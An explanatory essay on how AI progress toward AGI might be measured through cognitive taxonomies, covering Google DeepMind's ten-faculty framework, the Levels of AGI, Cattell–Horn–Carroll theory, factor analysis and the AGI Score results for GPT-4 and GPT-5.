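# Cognitive taxonomies for measuring progress toward AGI, and the abilities that still lack good tests

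## What it means to measure progress toward AGI by cognitive abilities

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Researchers have defined it in many ways and have never agreed on how to measure how close a given system comes. One proposal, which draws on psychology, is to list the abilities that make up human cognition, give AI systems and people the same tests of each ability, and compare the results. Such a structured list is called a cognitive taxonomy. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, presents the best-known recent taxonomy, which divides cognition into ten broad faculties, including memory, attention and reasoning. The paper is a proposal, and its score profiles are for hypothetical systems.

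### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 paper on arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. Gubrud argued that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could each make military confrontations unstable. By AGI he meant systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace a person in nearly any industrial or military operation. Such a system did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as it could do jobs such as running a mine or planning a battle.

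The term spread by another route. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book with the provisional title "Real AI". He thought the title too controversial and asked friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a former employee of his, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". (Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date this to 2001.) "Strong AI" was already in circulation, but philosophers used it for a claim about whether machines have minds. Goertzel also liked the echo of "general intelligence" in IQ research, though he conceded that no real system is ever fully general and that nobody has a clear idea what "intelligence" means. The book, *Artificial general intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007), used the name for research that openly aimed to engineer general intelligence in the short term.

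None of this came with a method of measurement. Legg described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, which leaves open which tasks and which people. He and Marcus Hutter later tried to define intelligence mathematically. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) recounts how they began by admitting that "nobody really knows what intelligence is" and ended with a single number for performance in decision making. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) adopts that number as its formal notion of progress, defined as a system's expected performance over all computable tasks or some other very broad set. It also calls the score hypothetical; nobody can test a system on every computable task. Legg and Hutter's formula gives simpler environments more weight, which they justified by Occam's razor, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial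 Superintelligence* rejects that justification.

### Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind made a more practical attempt in *Position* (2023). They reviewed nine definitions of AGI and proposed a framework called Levels of AGI, which rates a system on two dimensions. Performance, or depth, is how well the system does a task compared with people, and generality, or breadth, is the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard. A chess program, for example, can have very high performance with almost no generality.

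| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator | people working through Mechanical Turk |
| 1, Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | none yet |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none yet |
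| 4, Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | none yet |
| 5, Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold | none yet |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of people fluent in English. A general system must reach a level on most cognitive tasks to be placed there, and may do far better on some. The placements in the right-hand column date from September 2023, several generations of models ago. Morris and colleagues judged that the chatbots of that time wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but were still Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics.

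That judgement was an estimate, and the framework had no procedure for checking it. Placing a system properly requires a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as 500 algebra problems and an answer key. Morris and colleagues declined to propose one because they thought the work was too complex and needed many institutions and disciplines. They left open which tasks make up generality and whether some, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory. They also didn't specify what share of the tasks a system must pass, saying only that it should be very high but probably below 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything.

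They did point out that finding tasks people can typically do and a system cannot is enough to show that the system falls short of a level, but showing that it has reached the level takes a broad benchmark to which testers keep adding new tasks.

### Hard benchmarks, paid work, or abilities

One way to fill the gap is to pick something very hard and wait for a machine to do it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, for instance, proposed five tasks: understand a film, understand a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write a bug-free program of 10,000 lines, and turn mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbolic form. A hard benchmark shows clearly whether a system can do a particular task, and a failure can refute a claim of generality. A pass is harder to interpret. Morris and colleagues doubted that passing all five would be enough for AGI, because a system might do so and still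 lack an ability most people have. The total score also does little to show why a system failed.

A passing score can also mislead because of contamination, which is the presence of test items or their solutions in a model's training data. If a developer trains a model on a forum where someone has posted an olympiad problem and its solution, the model may reproduce the solution without being able to solve a similar problem. The standard defence is a held-out test, whose items the testers keep private. They might publish ten sample puzzles and run the other two hundred on their own machines. Burnell and colleagues complain that many of the good existing benchmarks are fully public.

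A second way to measure progress toward AGI is by economically useful work. OpenAI's charter reserves the term AGI for highly autonomous systems that do better than people at most economically valuable work, and Mustafa Suleyman suggested giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it could make $1 million in a few months. Such measures are directly relevant to employers and governments. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing systems on real workflows before deployment, and expect these tests to help predict economic effects. But economic value is an incomplete measure of general intelligence, because some abilities, such as artistic creativity or emotional intelligence, have no well-defined price. If the measure is value actually earned, a capable system can also score low for reasons unrelated to its abilities, such as when the law forbids its use or customers dislike it.

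Testing abilities separately can show why a system fails. Suppose an assistant has to book a trip under four constraints but breaks the third. A test of useful work would show only that the booking failed. The assistant might have lost track of the constraint, planned the steps badly, or not recognized that its answer was doubtful, and these problems need different fixes. Separate tests of memory, planning and self-monitoring could distinguish these causes. They could also show that a system that does well at today's paid tasks still lacks an ability that people have.

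The weakness of this approach is that test scores may not predict how a system performs in use. A low score on an attention test matters in practice only if the attention it measures affects what the system can do in use. Burnell and colleagues think there are good theoretical reasons to expect such a link for all ten of their faculties, but say the empirical work remains to be done. They regard tests of abilities and tests of deployment as complements, which seems right because a profile of abilities is no evidence that a particular product is fit for a particular job.

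### How psychology came to divide the mind

Testing abilities separately requires a reason to think they are distinct. Psychology has two main sources of such reasons, each based on a different kind of evidence.

The older one is correlation. When a large group of people takes a varied set of mental tests, the scores tend to correlate positively, so someone who does well on one test will probably do better than average on the others. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and *The inter-association between face processing, intelligence, and autistic-like nonverbal communication* describes how it tends to yield a common factor of intelligence. Charles Spearman named that factor *g* early in the twentieth century. To find such factors, psychologists use factor analysis to look for a smaller number of underlying variables that would produce the correlations between tests.

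A small invented example shows the reasoning. Six people take four tests.

| Person | Vocabulary | General knowledge | Number series | Pattern puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 13 | 15 | 13 |
| B | 13 | 15 | 9 | 9 |
| C | 11 | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| D | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 |
| E | 7 | 7 | 11 | 11 |
| F | 5 | 5 | 7 | 5 |

A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores have a perfect positive linear relation, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. Here vocabulary and general knowledge correlate at 0.89, and so do number series and pattern puzzles. Correlations between tests from different pairs are weaker but still positive. Vocabulary correlates at 0.37 with both number series and pattern puzzles, while general knowledge correlates at 0.43 with number series and 0.49 with pattern puzzles.

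A single underlying ability cannot account for these correlations. If it could, each test would have a loading, a number for how closely its scores follow that ability, and the correlation between any two tests would equal the product of their loadings. Multiplying the vocabulary–knowledge correlation by the series–puzzles correlation would then give the product of all four loadings, and so would multiplying the vocabulary–series correlation by the knowledge–puzzles correlation. But the first result is about 0.8 and the second is about 0.2.

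Two factors come close to reproducing the table. If the two verbal tests share one factor and the two puzzle tests share another, with every loading at about 0.94, each factor reproduces the strong correlation within its pair. The two factors must also correlate at a little under 0.5 to reproduce the weaker correlations across the pairs. A general factor above both would explain why they correlate. The table therefore suggests a hierarchy of four tests, two broad abilities, and perhaps one general ability at the top. The calculation doesn't name the factors, so a psychologist has to look at which tests go together and decide that one factor looks like acquired knowledge and the other like reasoning with unfamiliar material.

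A real analysis needs far more than six people. In 1993 John Carroll published a reanalysis of more than 460 datasets and found the same kind of structure, with narrow abilities at the bottom, broad ones in the middle and *g* at the top. *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* credits him with the field's first empirically grounded taxonomy of human cognitive abilities, and describes how his model merged with that of Raymond Cattell and John Horn, partly through chance consultations over a commercial test battery. Carroll accepted a general factor, while Cattell and Horn, as *Giftedness* notes, rejected a single overarching one. Kevin McGrew combined the two models in 1997 into the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory.

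The invented table uses CHC's two best-known broad abilities, crystallized and fluid intelligence. Crystallized intelligence covers acquired knowledge, and *Intelligence across humans and machines* places lexical knowledge and general verbal information under it. Fluid intelligence covers reasoning, and its narrow abilities include induction and quantitative reasoning. Other broad abilities include working memory, visual processing and processing speed. Researchers keep revising the list. *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* counts about eight broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones, and notes that new evidence led researchers to split one broad ability into learning efficiency and retrieval fluency. *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age* reports that leading CHC experts now see support for perhaps as many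 as 20 broad abilities.

Some of that instability comes from the method. The factors depend on which tests are included, so removing the two puzzle tests from the table would eliminate the reasoning factor even though the six people's abilities would be the same. Factor analysis also relies on differences between people, so an ability that everyone had to the same degree would not show up in the correlations, even if it were essential. This matters for AI because a system may lack an ability that every human test-taker has had.

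The second kind of evidence comes from experiments and studies of patients, which look for abilities that can fail separately. In 1953, surgeons treated the most famous patient, H.M., for epilepsy by removing the hippocampus and neighbouring tissue on both sides of his brain. *Memory in Psychiatric Disorders* reports that he could no longer form new long-term memories of facts or events, but could still recall events from before the operation and hold information in mind for a few seconds. He could also learn new skills. When the psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror, he improved over three days without ever remembering that he had done it before.

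A single case like this doesn't prove that two abilities are separate. As *Methodological issues and controversies in research on cognitive disorders* points out, a patient who fails one task and passes another may have found the second one easier. A double dissociation, where another patient shows the reverse pattern, is stronger evidence. For memory, *Developing the Concept of Working Memory* describes patients with a severe loss of short-term memory, who could repeat back only about two digits but still moved new information into long-term memory. Difficulty alone cannot explain both patterns, since neither task is easier for everybody.

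The boundaries between abilities are still debatable. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* argues that H.M.'s improvement on the mirror task does not show that skill is independent of factual knowledge, because he received and used spoken instructions every time he did the task.

Both traditions now inform AI testing. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues based an AGI score on CHC theory, while the DeepMind taxonomy draws on experiments, brain imaging, patient studies and computational models.

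### From a score to a profile

Whichever list of abilities a tester adopts, each test has to measure the ability it claims to measure. Psychologists call how well a test does this its construct validity. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a history quiz meant to test memory. If the system can search the internet during the quiz, its score reflects how well it searches.

A raw score also means little without a human baseline, which is the scores of a defined sample of people on the same tasks under the same conditions. If 1,000 adults take a 40-item attention test with the same instructions and tools as the system, the system's score of 31 can be ranked against theirs. A baseline also helps with the problem of unequal difficulty in the single-patient cases, because a system's low score on one test and high score on another are more informative once we know that people find the two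 tests about equally hard. However, the system's rank depends on who is in the sample. Morris and colleagues would compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A program that translates Finnish moderately well would beat nearly everyone in the representative sample but might fall below the median of the skilled adults.

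A system's cognitive profile consists of its standings on all the abilities. The profile is jagged when the strong and weak abilities lie far apart. For example, a hypothetical system might outperform 95% of people in reasoning but only 20% in attention. There are several ways to combine such standings into one number, but a plain average here would be 57.5, slightly above the human median, even though most people outperform the system in attention.

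## The ten faculties in Google DeepMind's taxonomy

Burnell and colleagues call each of the ten abilities at the top of their taxonomy a "faculty." Eight faculties are basic, and the other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composite, meaning they use several basic faculties together. An appendix breaks each faculty down into the narrower abilities that a tester would write tasks for.

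| Faculty | Definition | Main sub-abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | taking in and interpreting sensory information | vision, hearing, direct perception of text, combining the senses |
| Generation | producing outputs | text, speech and other sound, actions (moving a body, controlling a computer, using tools), internal thoughts |
| Attention | focusing limited resources on part of what is perceived or thought | capacity, selective attention, noticing unexpected changes |
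| Learning | acquiring knowledge, skills or behaviour | forming concepts, linking events, learning from rewards, from watching others and from practice, learning languages |
| Memory | keeping track of information over time | facts (semantic), events (episodic), skills (procedural), planned actions (prospective), forgetting what is out of date |
| Reasoning | drawing valid conclusions and inferences | deduction, induction, abduction (finding the likeliest explanation), analogy, mathematical reasoning |
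| Metacognition | knowing, monitoring and controlling one's own cognitive processes | knowledge of one's limits, judging confidence, noticing errors, correcting them |
| Executive functions | regulating thought and action in pursuit of goals | setting goals, planning, inhibitory control, cognitive flexibility, resolving conflicts between responses, working memory |
| Problem solving (composite) | finding effective solutions to problems in a domain | fluid reasoning; mathematical, algorithmic and commonsense problem solving; knowledge discovery |
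| Social cognition (composite) | interpreting social information and responding appropriately | reading social cues, theory of mind (reasoning about what others think and feel), social skills such as cooperation, negotiation, persuasion and deception |

Burnell and colleagues think the shortage of tests is worst for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

The taxonomy divides language among several faculties. Understanding a text or conversation falls under perception, producing sentences under generation, and picking up a new language under learning, while the number of languages a system knows counts towards its semantic memory. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026), which presents a rival taxonomy for language models, lists language and decision-making among the constructs that recur across psychology textbooks, so a taxonomy could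 reasonably make each a separate faculty.

### One task, several faculties

Suppose an assistant has to read 60 emails in which five friends discuss a weekend in Lisbon, then propose a plan and book it. It must understand the messages (perception) and pick out the few that give dates and budgets among the jokes (attention). Ana wrote in message 12 that she could leave on Friday at noon, but in message 41 that she couldn't leave before six. The assistant has to remember which message came later and drop the old time (memory). The friends keep mentioning "the usual place", so the assistant has to work out from the emails which restaurant they mean and use the name correctly from then on (learning).

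The flight lands at 20:50 and the desk with the keys to the flat closes at 21:00, so the assistant has to infer that the group can't collect them that evening (reasoning). It also has to put the bookings in a sensible order, keep a running total while comparing fares, and change the plan if someone else takes the flat (executive functions). Ben has replied "fine, whatever" to the idea of sharing a room, which may not be consent (social cognition). If the assistant can't tell, it should recognize its doubt and ask before paying (metacognition). Then it has to write to the group and operate the booking site (generation). Problem solving applies all these faculties to getting five people to Lisbon.

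Now suppose it books Ana on a flight at two o'clock. It may have skipped message 41, failed to discard the old time, compared the times incorrectly, or stuck to a plan it had already made. This is an example of task impurity. Any task needs several abilities, so a low score alone does not show which one failed. Simpler tests reduce the problem but probably can't remove it. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* reports that tests of strictly one attribute appear impossible to develop, even for people.

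### What a system does, and how it does it

Burnell and colleagues describe what a system can do and leave open how it does it. They take the distinction from the neuroscientist David Marr, who in 1982 proposed three levels for analysing anything that processes information. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the computational level concerns the abstract problem the system solves, the algorithmic level concerns the procedure it uses, and the implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out the procedure. For a pocket calculator, these would be addition, a method of carrying digits, and the circuits on the chip.

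Much research on human memory concerns mechanisms such as short-term and long-term memory. Burnell and colleagues leave that division out of the memory faculty because a machine may have nothing like it. They consider only how much a system can keep track of, for how long and how accurately. If one assistant saves Ana's departure time in a file and another still has her email in its input, both get the same credit for giving the right time on Monday.

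They don't keep to this rule everywhere. Thought generation, for instance, is an internal process, and they concede that it may be impossible to evaluate. Also, although the taxonomy describes what systems accomplish, many of its divisions come from research on how people do it. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* associates the methods of cognitive psychology with the algorithmic level and those of neuroscience with the implementation level. One reason to test skill learning separately from the learning of facts is that people such as H.M. can lose one and keep the other. But a machine might use a single mechanism for both, in which case its scores on the two tests would tend to rise and fall together.

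Burnell and colleagues call the taxonomy a starting point. They accept that parts of human cognition may be irrelevant to AI, and that AI systems have abilities people lack, such as perceiving distance with laser light (lidar) or generating images directly.

The taxonomy relies less on correlations between test scores than CHC theory does, and it has no general factor above the ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues cite process overlap theory on how faculties interact. This theory explains the correlations without a general ability. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* describes the theory as saying that each test item requires several mental processes, but no single process is necessary for every item. In this theory, scores correlate because the tests share some of their processes. For example, vocabulary tests and pattern puzzles might both require attention to the question,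 even though they have little else in common.

One clear advantage of basing the list on experiments is that they can reveal universal abilities that factor analysis misses, such as recognizing a cup from an unusual angle.

### Where the boundaries fall

Learning is acquiring knowledge, and memory is keeping it. A tester could separate them by giving a system an invented fact, such as a museum's new closing day, and asking about it immediately and again after 200 pages of other material. A system that answers questions about old facts but immediately gets the new one wrong has failed to learn it. If it is right at first and wrong later, its memory has failed. The distinction is harder to apply to a chatbot that uses a correction perfectly during a conversation but has lost it by the next day. By these definitions, that is a memory failure. But Burnell and colleagues also write, under learning,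 that AI systems should be able to learn and retain new knowledge over time, so a tester could count it against either faculty.

Working memory is the ability to manipulate information internally for some purpose, such as adding up fares while comparing flights. Burnell and colleagues place it under executive functions rather than memory because it coordinates memory, attention and sometimes reasoning. Diamond (2013), in *Executive Functions*, also counts it as one of three core executive functions, along with inhibition and cognitive flexibility. Psychologists often distinguish simple span tasks, in which people only store a list, from complex span tasks, in which they must also do some other processing. In DeepMind's taxonomy, simple span tasks would fit under memory and complex span tasks under executive functions.

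Selective attention is harder to classify. Burnell and colleagues put it under attention but note that psychologists often consider it an executive function, as Diamond does. In the flanker task, people respond to a symbol in the centre of a display and ignore the symbols on either side, which sometimes call for the opposite response. Ignoring the distracting symbols is perceptual inhibition, which DeepMind places under attention, while suppressing the wrong response is inhibitory control, which it places under executive functions. Diamond reports factor analyses in which these two kinds of inhibition correlated strongly and formed a single factor. In *Why improving and assessing executive functions*, Diamond (2016) also says that the line between working memory and attention seems arbitrary, since both rely on the same prefrontal system. If a tester uses flanker-like tasks for both faculties,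 one weakness will lower two scores in the profile.

The same difficulty affects metacognitive control, the use of self-knowledge to change what one is doing, as when a student stops revising the words she already knows. *Developmental trajectories of metacognitive processing and executive function* describes a conceptual overlap between this active side of metacognition and executive function, and *The Relationship between Executive Functions and Metacognition in College Students* finds that a small body of earlier research suggests a strong correlation. A tester can still separate control from monitoring. If a system's stated confidence drops after an error but it carries on with the same method, it has noticed the problem and failed to act on it. It is mostly a matter of convention whether that failure is classed as one of metacognitive control or of cognitive flexibility.

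Mathematics appears in two places. Mathematical reasoning means carrying out operations, including arithmetic and basic algebra, so it covers solving 3x + 5 = 20. Recognizing that a question about ticket prices calls for that equation is mathematical problem solving, which also draws on reading, knowledge and planning. A low score on word problems could therefore reflect a weakness in any of these. Burnell and colleagues similarly separate fluid reasoning from its components. CHC theory includes induction within fluid intelligence, but they place induction under reasoning. They place fluid reasoning, which is the use of patterns to solve unfamiliar problems, under problem solving. A "reasoning" score under one scheme is therefore not comparable with a "fluid reasoning" score under the other.

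People lack text perception because they read with their eyes, or by touch in braille, whereas a language model receives text as tokens, which are chunks of characters converted into numbers. The model doesn't have to recognize letters on a page, but the conversion loses information, which helps to explain why models have had trouble with spelling. Burnell and colleagues propose that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it visually. This standard is sensible for comprehension but less fair for a task such as counting the letters in a word, because the person can see the letters and the model may have received the word as a single token.

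These boundaries all come from the study of people, and the abilities of AI systems may not divide in the same way. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 language models text versions of 13 psychological tasks and found that cognitive groupings chosen in advance had no reliable predictive advantage over random groupings of the same size. They did not test DeepMind's ten faculties, but their result is a reason to treat the boundaries only as a way to organize tests until someone shows that they also separate abilities in machines.

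### What lies outside the ten

Speed is the most debatable exclusion. Burnell and colleagues leave it out because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They agree that it matters, since a self-driving car has to identify a hazard in time and an assistant that books a flight in a minute is more useful than one that takes six hours, and they recommend measuring it separately across all the faculties. CHC theory includes speed among its broad abilities, as does the AGI score that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues based on the theory. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) matches that score's processing-speed domain to two CHC abilities, cognitive processing speed and reaction time.

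There is some evidence that people's response speed is related to their fluid intelligence. In *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory*, Frischkorn and von Bastian (2021) reanalysed data from 237 young adults who took four tests of fluid intelligence and twelve tasks of executive processes. Factors for general response time correlated with fluid intelligence at between −0.17 and −0.36, so faster people tended to score higher. Factors specific to inhibition, task switching and removing items from working memory had smaller and inconsistent correlations, from 0.02 to −0.22.

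Excluding speed still seems right for AI. A company can make a model answer faster by buying better chips, without improving the answers. But time limits can still make scores depend on speed. In Frischkorn and von Bastian's data, the fluid intelligence tests had limits of 8 to 15 minutes, and any question a person didn't reach counted as wrong. A machine that finishes in seconds would have an advantage on such a test even if it reasoned no better than the people who ran out of time.

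The taxonomy also omits propensities, which are what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. Burnell and colleagues consider propensities such as risk-taking and alignment with human values critical for safety but beyond the scope of their paper. For example, the taxonomy lists the ability to mislead someone as a social skill but leaves out the tendency to do so. A test records only behaviour, which can reflect either ability or propensity. An assistant that books the shared room without asking Ben may be unable to recognize that it is unsure, or it may recognize this and tend to go ahead anyway. To tell these apart, a tester could repeat the task, this time telling the assistant explicitly to ask whenever it is unsure.

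Creativity is missing from the taxonomy because researchers have no agreed way to measure it. A common definition requires an output to be both novel and good, but judgements of quality are subjective and vary between fields, especially when the output is unlike anything before it. Burnell and colleagues add that novelty and quality may just be general features of intelligent behaviour. They cover parts of creativity under cognitive flexibility, world knowledge and problem solving.

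Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, gives creativity a more central place than the taxonomy does. According to Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026), he expects AGI to coincide with "true creativity", which includes asking the right scientific questions as well as answering them. The taxonomy covers part of this under knowledge discovery, the ability to generate new hypotheses and experiments. But it compares systems with ordinary adults, few of whom have ever produced a scientific hypothesis, so a system could score above most people and still fall far short of what Hassabis means.

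Tests of a system in deployment are also outside the ten, because Burnell and colleagues treat them as a complement to tests of abilities.

### Whether one weak faculty is enough to cause failure

Burnell and colleagues hypothesize that the ten faculties capture the key abilities a system needs to be highly capable and highly general. They add that a system with a significant weakness in any one of them will probably be unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do.

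The hypothesis depends heavily on what counts as a significant weakness. In one of their examples, it is a score below the human median on at least one faculty, a standard by which nearly everyone has a significant weakness. If scores on the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. If every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5 and the scores followed a normal distribution, the figure would be one in 11, so about 91% of people would still be below the median on at least one faculty. Someone just under the median on attention may fail a task that 51% of people can do, but it would be odd to call that a gap in general intelligence. The hypothesis is more interesting if it refers to severe weaknesses, such as a score in the bottom few per cent.

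Severe weaknesses in people do seem to have such effects. H.M., for example, could not have passed on a message the next day without a written note. For executive functions, Diamond reviews studies that link poor scores to low productivity, difficulty finding and keeping a job, and failure to follow medical treatment. These are associations, and they concern how well people do over months or years more than whether they can do a given task at all. Diamond's executive functions also include selective attention and form the basis for reasoning and planning, so the studies can't show that a weakness confined to DeepMind's narrower faculty would have the same effects.

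Process overlap theory gives a reason to doubt that a strong faculty can compensate for a weak one when general processes such as executive control are involved. Suppose a task has three necessary steps and a person succeeds at them with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the task is the product, about 0.16. If strength in one step could make up for weakness in another, the chance might instead be the average, about 0.67. In the theory, general processes combine like the product, and processes within one domain, such as verbal skills, combine more like the average. But the small correlations that Frischkorn and von Bastian found support the theory only in part, and their study did not test whether the processes multiply or add.

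Developers can also give an AI system tools to compensate for its weaknesses, such as a notebook or a search engine for a model with poor memory. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, so a notebook that works would raise the system's memory score and remove the weakness from its profile. This makes the hypothesis easier to defend, because it then applies only to weaknesses that remain when the system uses its tools.

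Failing at some ordinary tasks also doesn't imply a lack of general intelligence. A blind person can't drive a car, which most adults can do, but is as generally intelligent as anyone else. Burnell and colleagues allow for this in their discussion of perception, saying that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. But elsewhere they claim that lagging behind people in any one faculty would clearly show that a system cannot match the generality of human intelligence. Blindness suggests that this claim needs an exception, at least for parts of a faculty, and they don't explain how large a part a system could lack.

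The hypothesis is also more informative for some of the ten faculties than for others. It is nearly true by definition for problem solving, because a system that is bad at solving commonsense problems will fail at some everyday problems. For attention or metacognition, it is an empirical prediction. Learning is perhaps the clearest case in current AI. Hassabis said in February 2026 that models are "kind of frozen" when developers release them, and that they plan better over short periods than long ones. If so, a model without some added form of memory could not get better at a job by doing it, as a new employee does in the first month. His remark is an expert's impression, though, not a measurement of learning or planning.

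The word "some" makes the hypothesis very hard to refute, because a system with a weak faculty could succeed at a hundred ordinary tasks and still fail at the next one. Burnell and colleagues' more specific predictions are easier to test. They expect a system that cannot plan to struggle with long, multi-step tasks, and one with poor social understanding to do badly in complex interactions with people. A researcher could give short and long versions of the same jobs to two systems with similar scores on everything except planning. If the weaker planner did no worse than the other system on the long versions, that would count against the hypothesis for planning.

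## Other ways to divide the abilities, and whether they separate in AI systems

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) divides general intelligence into a different set of ten abilities, taken from CHC theory. It defines AGI as an AI whose cognitive abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper also scores real systems, which Burnell and colleagues have not done. Its co-authors include Kevin McGrew, who formulated CHC theory, and Gary Marcus, who proposed the film, novel and kitchen tasks.

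### The AGI Score

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* traces the list to a table of 16 broad abilities that McGrew compiled. Hendrycks and colleagues drop six physical or sensory abilities, such as smell and touch, and rearrange the rest into ten components. Each component is worth 10 points, and a total "AGI Score" of 100 counts as AGI.

In people, tests of reasoning with unfamiliar material strongly predict performance on other cognitive tests, which might justify giving reasoning extra weight. Hendrycks and colleagues note that this relation may not hold for AI systems, so they give reasoning the same weight as every other component.

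| Component | Example of a test and the result it requires | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | top grade on US Advanced Placement exams | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | at least 4 out of 6 on graduate admission essays | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | over 95% on school word problems | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 90th percentile on pattern puzzles | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 85% at spotting when a sight or sound matches the one two steps earlier | 2 | 4 |
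| Long-term memory storage | recalling 90% of a word list after 48 hours' worth of other experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | invented answers to under 5% of short factual questions | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | over 80% at reading clock faces | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | under 5.83% of words wrong when transcribing clear speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | reacting to a signal as fast as the average well-educated adult | 3 | 3 |
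| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Most components combine several tests. To test induction, a part of reasoning, for example, the testers use two private sets of Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker works out the rule behind a grid of figures and supplies the missing figure. They present the puzzles both as pictures and in words. In each format, a system earns no points below the human median, one point from the median up to the 90th percentile, and two points at or above that. GPT-5 earned two of the four points.

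The AGI Score is a list of tasks with no fixed dataset. Hendrycks and colleagues describe each task, give examples and often name a benchmark with a pass mark, but the tester decides whether the system can really do the task. Some pass marks earn the points if the system also passes checks for memorization, while others, such as the human-level scores on two theory-of-mind benchmarks, are only a minimum. This approach lets testers replace a benchmark once it leaks into training data, but it also means two testers can give the same system different scores, which Hendrycks and colleagues accept.

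### What pulled the scores down

GPT-5 lost 43 points: 10 on long-term memory storage, 7 on speed, 6 each on working memory, memory retrieval and visual processing, and a total of 8 on hearing, reasoning and knowledge.

To measure memory storage, a tester might give the system a phone number, a 3,000-word story or an invented cipher, let it accumulate 48 hours' worth of other experience, and ask about the material in a new session. Within the same session, a model could look back at the material in its context window, the text it can take in at once. Both models scored zero on every part of this component. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the deficit to amnesia and consider it perhaps the most significant bottleneck. GPT-5 got full marks for remembering short texts within a session, so it probably took in such material and lost it between sessions.

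The 30-point rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is harder to interpret because the total doesn't show how uneven the improvement was. At least 12 of those points came from tasks with images or sound, on which GPT-4 scored zero because the tested version could not process either. Reasoning contributed another 7 points and mathematics 6. Memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not improve.

The zero for memory also depends on a decision about tools. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for using a system's strengths to make up for its weaknesses, such as a huge context window in place of lasting memory, or internet search in place of accurate recall. To prevent this, they turn off external tools in the memory tests. One objection is that the line is arbitrary, because a model that writes out its reasoning before answering also uses one ability to support another, and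 nobody turns that off. Their case against long contexts is mostly practical, because long contexts take a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and don't scale to weeks of accumulated experience. These are good reasons to test memory over weeks, but weaker reasons to exclude a tool that would pass such a test. Hendrycks and colleagues would accept a built-in module that keeps adjusting the model's weights, but it is unclear under their rule whether notes that an assistant saves about its user are an external tool. Burnell and colleagues would count such notes if the notes were part of the system, so the same assistant could get a low memory score in one framework and a high one in the other.

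Burnell and colleagues make a different criticism, that existing efforts, including this one, miss part of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. The point about comparisons seems right, although the pattern puzzles have human percentiles and the pass marks for speech recognition are human error rates. A top grade on an Advanced Placement exam often puts a student at about the 80th percentile or better of those who took it, and all five visual reasoning benchmarks have the same pass mark of 80%. Hendrycks and colleagues report no human score for the whole set of tests. Few well-educated adults would get 100, since it requires multivariable calculus, a place in the top tenth on Raven's matrices and the ability to generate a short video. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a perfect score represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every area. Nobody knows what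 an ordinary graduate would score, so GPT-5's score of 57 doesn't mean that it is 57% of the way to matching one.

Hendrycks and colleagues also concede that their examples are specific to English and that other weights would be reasonable. The illustrative weights in *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025), which reflect how closely each ability relates to general intelligence in people, would raise GPT-5's total to about 64. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) re-scores the same data with averages that penalise weak components. To address worries about the total, Hendrycks and colleagues publish the profile with it. They point out that a system with 90 points and no memory storage would still be severely limited.

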